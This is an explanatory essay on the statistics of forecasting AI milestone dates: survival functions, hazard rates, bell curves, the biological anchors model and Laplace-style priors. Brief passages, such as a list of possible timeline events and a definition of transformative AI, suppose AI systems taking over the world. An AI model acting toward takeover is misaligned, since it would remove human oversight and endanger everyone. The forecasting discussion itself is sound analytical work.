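# Choosing distribution shapes and hazard rates for AI milestone forecasts

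## What must a forecast of an arrival date specify?

AI timeline forecasts estimate when artificial intelligence will reach a defined capability or have a defined effect on the world. A forecaster might ask when AI could do every job that people now do remotely, or when an AI company would rather lay off its programmers than stop using AI to write code. Researchers, forecasting websites, company executives and large surveys of scientists produce such estimates, many of which give a single year. More careful forecasters give a probability distribution, which spreads a total chance of 100% over the possible dates and, ideally, the possibility that the milestone is never reached.

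The shape of the distribution matters as much as its centre. Two people can agree that a milestone has an even chance of arriving by 2035 and still disagree about whether it could arrive next year, how much probability to put on dates as late as 2080, and what to believe if 2035 passes without it.

Nineteenth-century insurers first used reliability theory to set profitable rates for insuring ships and lives, according to NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards institute. Engineers now apply it to fuel pumps and memory chips, and a forecaster can use nearly all of the same mathematics by replacing "failure" with "arrival". But an engineer can run a thousand pumps and count the ones that break, whereas the history of AI happens only once, so a probability in an AI forecast measures the forecaster's degree of belief.

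### Four descriptions of one curve

The milestone is the capability or effect being forecast, and the arrival time T is the unknown time from now until it is reached. The cumulative probability F(t) is the chance that the milestone has arrived by time t. Anyone with a fixed deadline, such as a ministry that needs a law in force before the milestone, wants to know F(t) at that deadline.

The survival function S(t) = 1 − F(t) is the chance that the milestone has not arrived by t. It is useful to people whose work takes time to have an effect. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord uses it when considering whether to write another book. The milestone is transformative AI, which roughly means AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the pace of science. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have a substantial effect,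 and puts about a 20% chance on transformative AI arriving within that time. S(5) is therefore about 0.8, and the book keeps about 80% of the value it would have with no deadline.

The density f(t) is the slope of F, measured in chance per year. It is the humped curve that forecasters usually draw. The area under it between two dates, F(t₂) − F(t₁), is the chance, as judged today, that arrival falls between them. A planner can use it to compare different periods.

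The hazard rate is the density divided by the survival function:

h(t) = f(t) / S(t)

The hazard rate is the chance of arrival per unit of time, given that the milestone has not yet arrived. NIST compares it to a speedometer reading, which can change from one moment to the next. Suppose a forecast gives a 10% chance that the milestone has not arrived by the start of 2040, and a 5% chance that it arrives during 2040. If it has not arrived by January 2040, someone who still trusts the forecast should put the chance of arrival that year at 50%. A planner who must decide each year whether to keep a precaution in place needs the hazard rate.

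A hazard rate is a rate per unit of time rather than a probability, so it can be larger than 1. At a constant rate of h per year, the chance of arrival within a year is 1 − exp(−h), which is about 16% for a rate of 0.17 and 86% for a rate of 2.

The density is the speed at which S falls, so h(t) equals −S′(t)/S(t), which is the slope of −ln S(t). Adding up that slope from now, when S = 1, gives

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du)

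The cumulative hazard is the integral of the hazard rate over time. A steady rate of 0.1 a year for seven years gives a cumulative hazard of 0.7. The probability that the milestone has still not arrived is then exp(−0.7), or just under one half, so the median wait is about seven years. IEEE's *Hazard Function* notes that anyone who knows the hazard rate at all times can recover the entire distribution. The converse matters more for AI forecasts. Anyone who draws a distribution also commits to a view of how the hazard rate will rise or fall, perhaps without having thought about it.

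### Mode, median and mean

The mode is the date at which the density peaks. The median is the date by which the cumulative probability reaches 50%. The mean is the average of all possible dates, each weighted by its probability. On a symmetric bell curve, all three are the same date. On a right-skewed curve, which has a longer tail towards late dates, the mode usually comes first and the mean last.

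The mean is the least useful summary for AI milestones. For any waiting time, it equals the area under the survival function, ∫₀^∞ S(t) dt. If a forecaster allows a 3% chance that the milestone never arrives, S never drops below 0.03, so the area is infinite. If the forecaster doesn't assign "never" a numerical value, the mean is undefined. Engineers rarely face this problem because NIST's lifetime models assume that every unit eventually fails. Any chance of "never" requires the cumulative hazard to level off, and for a 3% chance it does so at −ln 0.03, about 3.5. The median stays finite as long as "never" has a probability below one half.

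Even if a forecast gives no probability to the milestone never arriving, its mean depends heavily on the latest dates, which forecasters know least about. If the last 10% of the probability moves ninety years later, the mean moves nine years later, but the median and mode don't change. A forecaster can report the mean conditional on the milestone arriving, but then also has to report the probability that it arrives.

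Confusing modes with medians has already misled newspaper readers. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their modal year and their medians were somewhat later. When the same group published new forecasts, the Guardian, the Independent and other papers reported a delay. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) objects that these articles compared an old mode with the date a computer model gives when every input is set to its median value. When several inputs are uncertain, that date can be far from the median of the model's simulated dates.

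Between April 2025 and January 2026, the median forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, AI 2027's lead author, moved from 2028 to December 2030, or about two and a half years. His mode moved from 2027, the year in the scenario, to 2028. Subtracting the old mode from the new median gives about three and a half years, but that figure doesn't measure a change in his opinion because it compares two different statistics.

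### Conditioning on "not yet"

When time passes and nothing arrives, the early part of the distribution is dead. The forecaster strikes it out and scales up the rest so that it again totals 100%. The chance of arrival within the next s years, given no arrival by t, is

[F(t + s) − F(t)] / S(t)

If the milestone has not arrived by a given date, scaling up the remaining probability raises the density and the survival function by the same factor, so the hazard rates for later dates do not change. The passage of time is enough to move the median, but a forecaster has to learn something besides non-arrival to change the future hazard rates.

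Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026, as Ord reports it, is for the arrival of an AI system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The mode was 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 (10% cumulative probability) to some point after 2050 (90%). Ord also divided the probability by US presidential term: 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later.

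The chance of no arrival before the second of those terms is 100% − 28% = 72%, so the chance of arrival during it, given "not yet" at its start, is 35/72, or 49%. The yearly rate, which NIST calls the "average failure rate", is the fall in ln S over the term divided by the term's length, which here is (ln 0.72 − ln 0.37)/4, or about 0.17. The current term had about 2.8 years left when Ord wrote.

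| Period | Chance seen from early 2026 | Chance of "not yet" at the start | Chance given "not yet" | Average yearly hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To January 2029 | 28% | 100% | 28% | 0.12 |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 72% | 49% | 0.17 |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 37% | 35% | 0.11 |
| After January 2037 | 24% | 24% | – | at most 0.06 up to the end of 2050 |

The last rate follows from the 80% interval. At least 10% of the probability lies beyond 2050, so S can fall from 0.24 to no lower than 0.10 in those fourteen years.

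The hazard rate rises and then falls, while the density falls throughout, averaging about 10 percentage points per year in the first period, just under 9 in the second and about 3 in the third. The hazard rate goes up by almost half between the first two periods because more than a quarter of the probability falls before 2029. Four-year averages also hide changes within a period. If the median of December 2030 belongs to this same curve, as seems likely, the hazard rate in the second period averages about 0.19 before that date and 0.14 after it.

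Because the rate falls, seven years without an arrival would hardly shorten the median wait. In early 2026 the median was a little under five years away. If the milestone had not arrived by January 2029, the new median would be the date at which S reaches 0.36, which is about the start of 2033, four years later. If it had still not arrived by January 2033, the median would move past January 2037, again more than four years away.

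A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data would narrow its uncertainty about when automated coding will arrive. The group said it probably would, but that it might become less confident if arrival began to look later, because the probability would then be spread over more years of the right tail. It gave the projected slowdown in the growth of computing power and the human research workforce as a reason for the long tail.

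Kokotajlo has since revised this forecast. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the median for the milestone about a year and a half earlier, and by November *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35–65% chance of arrival before 2028. The same arithmetic applies to any version of the forecast.

### The case for broad timelines

No single year sums up Kokotajlo's early-2026 curve well. Its one visible feature is the peak in 2028, but Kokotajlo thought arrival by then unlikely. The peak also depends on the length of the intervals used. The most likely year falls in the current presidential term, but the most likely term is the next one. The median is a better summary, but Ord expects almost everyone who hears "4 years" to understand something like three to five, when Kokotajlo meant a 10% chance of arrival within one year and a 10%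 chance that it takes more than twenty-five. Ord imagines a policymaker finally understanding the forecast and replying that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen. Ord thinks that is a pretty good summary, though it slightly understates the information in the curve.

Naming a single year also causes problems after that year has passed. Ord writes that most people treat it as the moment when they may start complaining that the event has not happened, and they may then dismiss the forecaster, or a whole community, as discredited. A government that planned only for the next presidential term, because 35% is the largest of the four probabilities, would ignore the other 65%. It would have no hedge against early arrival and would pass up slow projects that would be valuable if arrival is late.

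Ord's larger claim is that people should hold broad timelines instead of choosing between short and long ones. One reason is that well-informed people from different fields have disagreed for years, and a forecaster with a narrow range has to treat the others as very unlikely to be right. Another is that the experts' own distributions are already wide. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil each forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians differed greatly, but their curves overlapped a good deal and had the same skewed shape, stretched by different amounts. Ord suggests that averaging the three would be reasonable.

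Ord's distribution for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. In an August 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord kept the 2038 median and could not rule out arrival within nine months. The same calculation as before gives average hazard rates of about 0.035 a year for the first three years, 0.065 from then until the median, and 0.018 from the median to year 100. Ord's forecast and Kokotajlo's from early 2026 therefore both have a hazard rate that rises and then falls, although their medians are about eight years apart.

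The argument from disagreement is the weaker of the two because it works only to the extent that the experts are forecasting the same event, and often they are not. Among the forecasts that Ord collects, Erdil's median of 2045 is for the full automation of remote work, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's earlier median of 2032 was for AI that learns on the job as easily as a person does. The spread between such dates reflects both disagreement about the future of AI and differences in the question.

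### Fixing the milestone first

In reliability work, NIST leaves it to the engineer and the customer to define what counts as a failure before a study begins. AI forecasters often skip this step. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, lists six events that people may have in mind when they talk about timelines:

- the development of a system with particular capabilities
- some effect on the physical world
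- the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome
- AI taking over AI research, with humans out of the loop
- a visible takeover by AI
- the death of everyone

Some of these events could happen years apart, and some may never happen, so the distribution of arrival dates can have a finite mean for some events but not for others.

Milestones that sound close together can also be far apart in time. The AI Futures Project forecasts both an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work, and the expert-level AI of the worked example. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's medians for the two were late 2029 and December 2030, about a year apart. His colleague Eli Lifland's were early 2032 and January 2035, about three years apart. If someone compared Kokotajlo's date for the second milestone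 with Lifland's date for the first, the two forecasters would seem to nearly agree, even though their dates for the second milestone were four years apart.

Any definition will leave some vagueness. Ord compares general AI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can see it clearly from the valley, but once they are in the mist they cannot say which step took them into it. Ord accepts this vagueness in order to forecast what matters, which is the deadline for preparing. But people may then be unable to agree on the year of arrival, even afterwards, in which case nobody can score the forecast. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* instead tries to state Anthropic's prediction precisely enough for events to prove it true or false.

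A forecast must also specify its conditions, which even specialists have left unclear. In the August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that they had not made clear whether they were forecasting when milestones would actually appear or when they would appear if development went as fast as technically feasible. Their supplementary materials had implied the first, but some of the authors had explicitly assumed the second. From that update onwards, the forecasts assume the fastest feasible pace.

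Whether a forecast predicts actual arrival or assumes the fastest feasible pace affects the shape of the curve as well as its position. A forecast of actual arrival must account for possible regulation, a negotiated pause or a war over chip factories, all of which add probability at late dates and perhaps at "never". A forecast that assumes the fastest feasible pace excludes these delays, so its right tail can be thinner even when both forecasters agree about the technology.

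## When does a symmetric bell curve suit an arrival date?

The normal distribution, or bell curve, is what most people have in mind when they give a best guess plus or minus some years. It has two parameters, a centre μ and a standard deviation σ. The milestone is as likely to arrive three years before μ as three years after. The 80% interval extends 1.28σ on either side of μ.

### Many small delays

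The textbook reason for using a bell curve is the central limit theorem. The sum of many independent quantities tends towards a normal distribution, even if each of them is lopsided, as long as none accounts for much of the total variation. Suppose a building project has 25 steps in sequence, and each takes two months on average with a standard deviation of one month. The project takes 50 months on average, but its standard deviation is only √25 = 5 months, because steps that finish early partly offset steps that run late.

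Delays in some steps and time saved in others tend to cancel out when the steps are independent. If a shortage of electricians slows every step at once, the delays add up. Even a correlation of 0.2 between each pair of steps raises the standard deviation of the total time from 5 months to 12.

The argument for a symmetric bell curve also fails when one step dominates. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, estimates in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) that a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five years. US environmental reviews alone averaged about four and a half years between 2010 and 2018, so the opening date of a factory that needs one depends largely on that single procedure.

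Unlike the builder, a forecaster of AI capabilities can't check whether the remaining steps are many, small and independent, because nobody has a list of the steps left towards AI that can do any remote job.

### A resource gap and a growth rate

There is a less obvious argument for the bell curve that doesn't need a list of steps. Suppose the milestone requires an amount N of some resource, such as the computing power (or "compute") used to train an AI model. The amount available today is R₀, and it grows exponentially at a known rate g. The milestone arrives when supply reaches N, which gives

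T = ln(N/R₀) / g

The forecaster doesn't know the required amount N, perhaps not even to within a factor of ten. If the uncertainty about ln N follows a bell curve, so does the uncertainty about the arrival date T, because the formula only shifts ln N by a constant and divides it by another. A lognormal N therefore gives a normal T. Under steady exponential growth, each factor of ten in N adds the same number of years to T.

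The calculation is easier in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Suppose the gap is 5 orders of magnitude with a standard deviation of 1, and supply grows by 0.5 a year, which is slightly more than tripling. The expected wait is 5/0.5 = 10 years, and the standard deviation is 1/0.5 = 2 years. An uncertainty range of ten thousand to a million times today's compute therefore becomes a forecast of 10 ± 2 years.

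That precision comes entirely from treating g as known. With the same gap, growth rates of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 give waits of 20, 10 and 5 years. Halving the rate from 0.5 adds ten years, while doubling it removes only five. If the three rates are equally likely, the forecast is right-skewed, with a median wait of 10 years and a mean of 11.7.

The growth rate can also change over time. The table applies a few such changes to the same gap of 5 ± 1 orders of magnitude.

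| Growth, in orders of magnitude a year | 10% date (years from now) | Median | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 throughout | 7.4 | 10 | 12.6 |
| 0.5, then 0.25 after year 10 | 7.4 | 10 | 15.1 |
| 0.5, then 0.25 after year 4 | 10.9 | 16 | 21.1 |
| 0.5, then 1.0 after year 10 | 7.4 | 10 | 11.3 |

Whether a slowdown skews the curve depends on when it happens relative to the forecaster's median. If the median is year 10, a slowdown that year stretches only the late half of the curve, because the early half covers cases where the milestone has already arrived. A slowdown in year 4 comes before almost all of the probability, so it moves the curve later and widens it but leaves it nearly symmetric.

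### The biological anchors forecast

The best-known forecast with this structure is now mainly of historical interest. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, meaning one with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution, using the algorithms of 2020. The forecast then asks when somebody could afford that much. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. Six comparisons with biology supplied the estimates:

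| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A human brain's computation from birth to about 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-scale network that learns from episodes of about half a minute | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-scale network, episodes of about nine hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
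| Long horizon | A brain-scale network, episodes of about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | – | 10% |

Cotra adjusted both ends. Some of the distributions put a fair amount of probability on amounts of compute that companies could already buy. The game-playing system AlphaStar had used about 10²³ FLOP for around $1 million, and if so little were enough, some company would probably have built transformative AI already. Cotra set the probability below 10²³ FLOP to zero and reduced it for amounts up to 10²⁷ FLOP, which removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's. At the other end, Cotra treated the 10% assigned to "none of these" as a 10% chance of no transformative AI this century.

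In the forecast, compute per dollar doubles about every two and a half years, and better algorithms halve the compute required every two to three years. Spending on the largest training run rises to about $1 billion by 2025 and then doubles roughly every two years. All three trends eventually level off.

The resulting curve is far from symmetric. Epoch AI's review of timeline forecasts gives the curve's 10% date as 2031, its median as 2052 and its 90% date as after 2100. A bell curve with the same first two dates would reach 90% in 2073. The cumulative probability is 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, so the average hazard rate is about 0.008 a year in the 2020s, 0.028 from 2030 to 2050, and 0.018 over the following fifty years. The hazard rate falls after 2050 because growth slows and because some of the hypotheses put the requirement out of reach.

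The curve also shifts a lot when the inputs change. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists Cotra's own estimates of the chance of transformative AI by 2036: 2% with conservative inputs, 18% with her best guesses and 45% with aggressive ones. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* put growth estimates from superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, into the model and got about 35% by 2070. When asked directly, the median superforecaster said 3.75%, so their expectation of slower growth explains only part of their disagreement with Cotra.

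In 2022 Cotra brought the median forward to 2040. Epoch AI, which filled gaps in published forecasts with a fitted gamma distribution, gives the new 80% interval as 2026 to 2077. The chance of arrival was 15% by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050, so it rose by 3.5 percentage points a year in the 2030s and by only one in the 2040s. The slowdown is again due to the supply of compute, because spending can climb quickly from a low base but not once each model costs tens of billions of dollars. The slowdown at 2040 is probably too abrupt, since uncertainty about when the spending boom would end would smooth it out.

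The largest error was in the growth rate. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares the forecast with measurements of "effective compute", which is compute multiplied by gains from better algorithms. Cotra expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Most of the difference came from algorithms, which improved about threefold a year instead of 1.3-fold. Cotra had warned that this input had the least research behind it, and had based it mainly on one study of image classifiers. Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which added AI's contribution to AI research, had a median of 2043. When John Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's model, the result was 2030.

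The strange-looking anchors mattered much less. Astral Codex Ten reports that dropping all of them except a human-brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. This follows from the formula for T, in which growth of 3.6-fold a year closes a gap of twelve orders of magnitude in about 22 years, and growth of 10.7-fold a year closes it in about 12. Cotra would have had to misjudge the requirement by a factor of several hundred thousand to produce the same ten-year error.

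Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research had already objected in 2022 that the model was overconfident because it used single values for variables such as the speed of algorithmic progress. I think the most useful lesson of the episode for choosing a shape is that the model had a wide, carefully built distribution over the gap but none over the quantity that moved the date most.

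### Will compute growth slow around 2030?

Growth in AI computing had not collapsed by late 2026. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* found that the record power capacity of a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The case for a slowdown depends on what further growth would require.

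Construction time is one constraint on the growth of compute. A company can rent a small amount of compute almost at once and buy tens of thousands of chips in about half a year, but a data centre takes one to two years, and a very large one with its own power plant takes two to three. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between planning a project and using it, and expects investors to wait for results before paying for the next increase. At its 2025 growth rate of 2.2-fold a year, OpenAI's stock of compute would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030. The longer waits would delay this to around 2035, roughly halving the average growth rate.

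Companies are also using up some easier sources of growth. Longer training runs supplied about a third of the increase in training compute since 2018, but runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and Epoch AI expects the leading models to reach that limit around 2027. Top companies can also take a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* put OpenAI's share at 10–15% at the end of 2025, so its compute could grow faster than the world total for a few years, but not indefinitely.

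There is also a respectable case against a slowdown around 2030. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) projects that, if trends hold, the largest models of 2030 will use a thousand times the compute of the largest in 2025, and argues that revenue could justify the hundreds of billions of dollars this would cost. Data centres can also be built faster than usual, as xAI showed by finishing Colossus in 122 days. A slowdown around 2030 is still likely enough to include in a forecast, but its date and size are uncertain.

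Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what a slowdown would do to capabilities. They used the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. In their model it depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms, and algorithms improve through experiments that themselves need compute. Since the time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that

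growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of compute

with c constant. If compute growth halves, so does the growth of the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues use OpenAI's spending projections, which imply that compute growth will slow from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI that completes one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. The table shows the same stretching of late dates.

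The evidence for a constant c is modest. Within two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, the log of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the log of training compute, flattening somewhat at the top. The forecasting model also assumes that compute, not research labour, limits algorithmic progress, which rules out a runaway acceleration from AI doing its own research.

### What could skew a date to the left

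If growth speeds up partway through, late dates move closer together and the curve has its longer tail on the early side, as in the last row of the growth table. The most obvious possible cause is AI that accelerates AI research. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) includes this effect and the possibility that each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. It also includes limits on chips, investment, energy and recruitment, which slow growth.

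A substitute technology could also shrink the late tail. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to Cotra's dates, arguing that if the existing approach were going to take until the 2050s, people would probably find a better one first. Astral Codex Ten notes that no new approach has appeared yet, because the existing one produced results sooner.

Even forecasters who take acceleration seriously have ended up with a long right tail. In December 2025, Lifland's 10%, 50% and 90% dates for the Automated Coder were mid-2027, mid-2032 and 2085, which put the median five years after the 10% date and more than fifty years before the 90% date. Lifland had moved the median later than the model's output, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. Acceleration does little to shorten the late tail, which consists largely of scenarios where it doesn't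 happen.

### Growing confidence after a missed date

A bell curve over dates has no starting point, so some of its probability can fall in the past. A forecast of 10 ± 8 years puts about 11% before today. The forecaster can cut that part off and rescale the rest, but the result is no longer symmetric, and its median moves from 10 years to about 11.

A bell curve's tails are also very thin. A bell curve with Lifland's 10% date and median would have a standard deviation of 3.9 years. That would put 2085 more than thirteen standard deviations after the median, yet Lifland gives a 10% chance to dates beyond 2085.

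The hazard rate causes the most trouble. With z = (t − μ)/σ, it is

h(t) = φ(z) / (σ[1 − Φ(z)])

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. For large z this is close to z/σ, so the hazard rate rises without limit, by about 1/σ² each year. The table shows a forecast centred on the start of 2032 with a standard deviation of 3 years.

| No arrival by the start of | Chance of this, on the original curve | Hazard rate per year | Chance of arrival in the next year |
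|---|---|---|---|
| 2032 | 50% | 0.27 | 26% |
| 2035 | 16% | 0.51 | 43% |
| 2038 | 2.3% | 0.79 | 57% |
| 2044 | 0.003% | 1.41 | 77% |

If the milestone still hasn't arrived by 2038, six years after the best-guess date, its chance of arriving in the next year is about 57% under the model, more than twice what it was at the best-guess date.

A symmetric bell curve can be reasonable for a visible project near completion. If a data centre is six months late but the buildings are up and only the grid connection is missing, it is more likely to open in the next month than it was in any earlier month. Inspectors can see how much work remains and that the amount is shrinking.

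For an AI milestone, the growing confidence has to come from the gap model, which supports it only under two conditions. First, compute must have kept growing. If a moratorium froze it in 2033, the milestone would come no closer, but a bell curve over calendar years would keep raising the hazard rate. Second, the compute requirement must have a thin upper tail, so that each failure at a higher level of compute means the required level is close. Cotra's weights don't meet this condition, because once compute had passed every anchor without success, only "none of these" would remain, and the hazard rate would fall towards zero.

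A long delay is also evidence against the bell curve. Suppose a forecaster gave 95% weight to a bell curve of 2032 ± 3 years and 5% to a slower view. Under the slower view, there is an even chance of no arrival by 2038 and, if that happens, a 5% chance of arrival in the following year. If the milestone had not arrived by 2038, the slower view would hold 54% of the weight, and the combined chance of arrival in the next year would be 29%, compared with 57% under the bell curve alone.

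## What follows from a constant but unknown yearly chance?

A bell curve makes a forecaster more confident with every year of delay. The simplest alternative is a hazard rate that never changes. At a rate of λ a year, the cumulative hazard after t years is λt, and the arrival time has an exponential distribution:

S(t) = exp(−λt)

The median wait is ln 2/λ, or about 14 years when the yearly rate λ is 0.05. The median determines the rest of the curve, so a forecaster who picks an exponential distribution with a median of 10 years also gives a 10% chance of arrival within about 18 months and a 10% chance of a wait longer than 33 years. The coming year is always the most likely single year for arrival, because the density is highest today.

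The exponential distribution is memoryless, meaning that after t years without an arrival, the chance of waiting at least s more is S(t + s)/S(t) = exp(−λs), the same as at the start. Each year without an arrival therefore moves the median one year later. If a forecaster's median in January 2027 is January 2037 and nothing has happened by January 2030, the median is then January 2040. Radioactive atoms decay this way because an atom that has lasted a century is identical to a new one.

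Nobody knows the yearly chance for AI, though, so a forecaster has to lower their estimate of it as attempts fail. Tom Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), accepts that 1/300 a year might be reasonable when a research field begins. That estimate would be absurd after 10,000 years of failed attempts, but a forecaster who treated the rate as known and constant would still give 1/300.

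### Why the average rate falls

Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to two possible yearly chances of arrival, 20% and 2%. The chance for the first year is the average, 11%. Ten years without an arrival would happen 11% of the time if the true figure is 20%, and 82% of the time if it is 2%. After ten such years, Bayes' rule cuts the weight on the higher figure from 50% to 12%, and the forecaster's chance of arrival in the following year is about 4%. After twenty years without an arrival, it is 2.3%.

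Each year that passes without the milestone is evidence of a low yearly chance, so the forecaster's estimate of that chance falls, even though the true chance stays the same.

The same thing happens with any spread of beliefs about a constant rate. The survival function is the average of exp(−λt) over the possible rates, written E[exp(−λt)], and the hazard rate is

h(t) = E[λ exp(−λt)] / E[exp(−λt)]

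This is the average of λ after weighting each rate by its chance of lasting until t without an arrival. Differentiating it gives

h′(t) = −Var(λ | no arrival by t)

A variance is never negative, so the hazard rate can't rise. It falls as long as the forecaster is at all uncertain about λ, and falls fastest when that uncertainty is greatest.

### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen on each of the past n days. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of sunrise, and initially considered all values of that chance between 0 and 1 equally likely.

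For a milestone, let q be the unknown chance of success in each trial. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ, so after seeing them the forecaster's density for q is (n + 1)(1 − q)ⁿ. The chance of success on the next trial is the average of q:

∫₀¹ q (n + 1)(1 − q)ⁿ dq = 1/(n + 2)

The chance that the next m trials all fail is (n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × …, which cancels to (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

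Davidson applies the rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. Researchers usually date the field of AI to a 1956 meeting at Dartmouth, which gives 64 yearly failures by 2020. The chance of success is then 1/66 in the next year and 1 − 65/81, or about 20%, by 2036.

Davidson works this out mainly to reject it. Under the same rule, the people at Dartmouth would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in their first year of work and a 91% chance of arriving within ten years. The ten-year figure rises to 99% if each trial lasts a month instead of a year, and falls to 83% if each lasts two years.

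*A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) gives a similar example with earthquakes. A region has had none for a decade. A seismologist who counts the decade as a single trial puts the chance of another quiet decade at 2/3, while a colleague who counts ten yearly trials gets 11/21. As the trials get shorter, the answer approaches 1/2. The two disagree only because the first assumes at the start that all values for the chance of an earthquake per decade are equally likely, while the second assumes this for the chance per year.

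### The continuous version

Doing away with trials removes the problem. Let the forecaster's belief about the rate λ follow a gamma distribution, with density proportional to λ^(v−1) exp(−bλ). (The gamma curve here describes the rate, not the arrival time.) Its average is v/b. Seeing t years without an arrival multiplies the density by exp(−λt), which simply turns b into b + t. Averaging over λ gives

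S(t) = (1 + t/b)^(−v)  and  h(t) = v/(b + t)

This waiting time follows a Lomax distribution, which is a Pareto distribution (the power law often used to model large fortunes) shifted to start at zero. The parameter b works like a number of imagined years of failure before the real ones. For the same average rate, a larger v means the forecaster is more certain of it.

The table compares four forecasts with a median of 20 years.

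| Belief about the rate | 10% date (years from now) | 90% date | Hazard rate now | Hazard rate after 20 years without arrival | Median further wait at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known exactly | 3.0 | 66 | 0.035 | 0.035 | 20 years |
| v = 2 | 2.6 | 104 | 0.041 | 0.029 | 28 years |
| v = 1 | 2.2 | 180 | 0.050 | 0.025 | 40 years |
| v = 0.5 | 1.6 | 660 | 0.075 | 0.019 | 80 years |

Greater uncertainty about the rate makes both early and late arrival more likely. It moves the early end of the forecast by little more than a year and the late end by centuries. With v = 1, each year that passes without the milestone adds a year to the median further wait, so the median date moves two years later. When v is 1 or less, the mean wait is infinite, even though the milestone is certain to arrive eventually.

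For an event that has never happened, Sevilla and Erdil recommend setting v = 1 and b = T, where T is how long people have been watching for it. The chance of no arrival in the next t years is then 1/(1 + t/T). For T = 64 and t = 16, this gives a 20% chance of arrival, the same as Laplace's rule.

It also matches a rule from the astrophysicist Richard Gott, under which anything that has lasted T years has an even chance of lasting another T. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, a critique from 2000, argues that most things have characteristic time scales, which the starting distribution should reflect. A person's death rate, for example, is low for decades and then climbs quickly. Our knowledge of research goals is less exact, but we do know that ambitious projects rarely succeed in their first year. A forecaster who sets b to the years of failure alone ignores this.

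### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson keeps the constant unknown chance but changes the starting belief about it. He imagines someone isolated since 1956 who has received only annual figures on the resources going into AI research and the news that AGI has not arrived, and asks what that person should expect in 2021.

In place of Laplace's even spread, Davidson uses a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is

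v / (v/p + n)

The number of trials until success then has a beta-geometric distribution. This is the discrete counterpart of the Lomax distribution, with v/p in place of b.

The first-trial probability p matters most, and Davidson estimates it from the history of other projects. Eleven ambitious goals that scientific fields did reach took a median of 75 years, though a list of only successes overstates the odds. Perhaps two past technologies have changed work and society as much as AGI might, which suggests a value below 1/130. Applying a value above 1/100 to the other transformative technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020 would predict an implausible number of breakthroughs. Davidson considers all these arguments fairly weak, and settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100 with a best guess of 1/300.

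| First-trial probability | Chance in the next year, after 64 failures | Chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/66 | 20% |
| 1/50 | 1/114 | 12% |
| 1/100 | 1/164 | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 1/364 | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 1/1064 | 1.5% |

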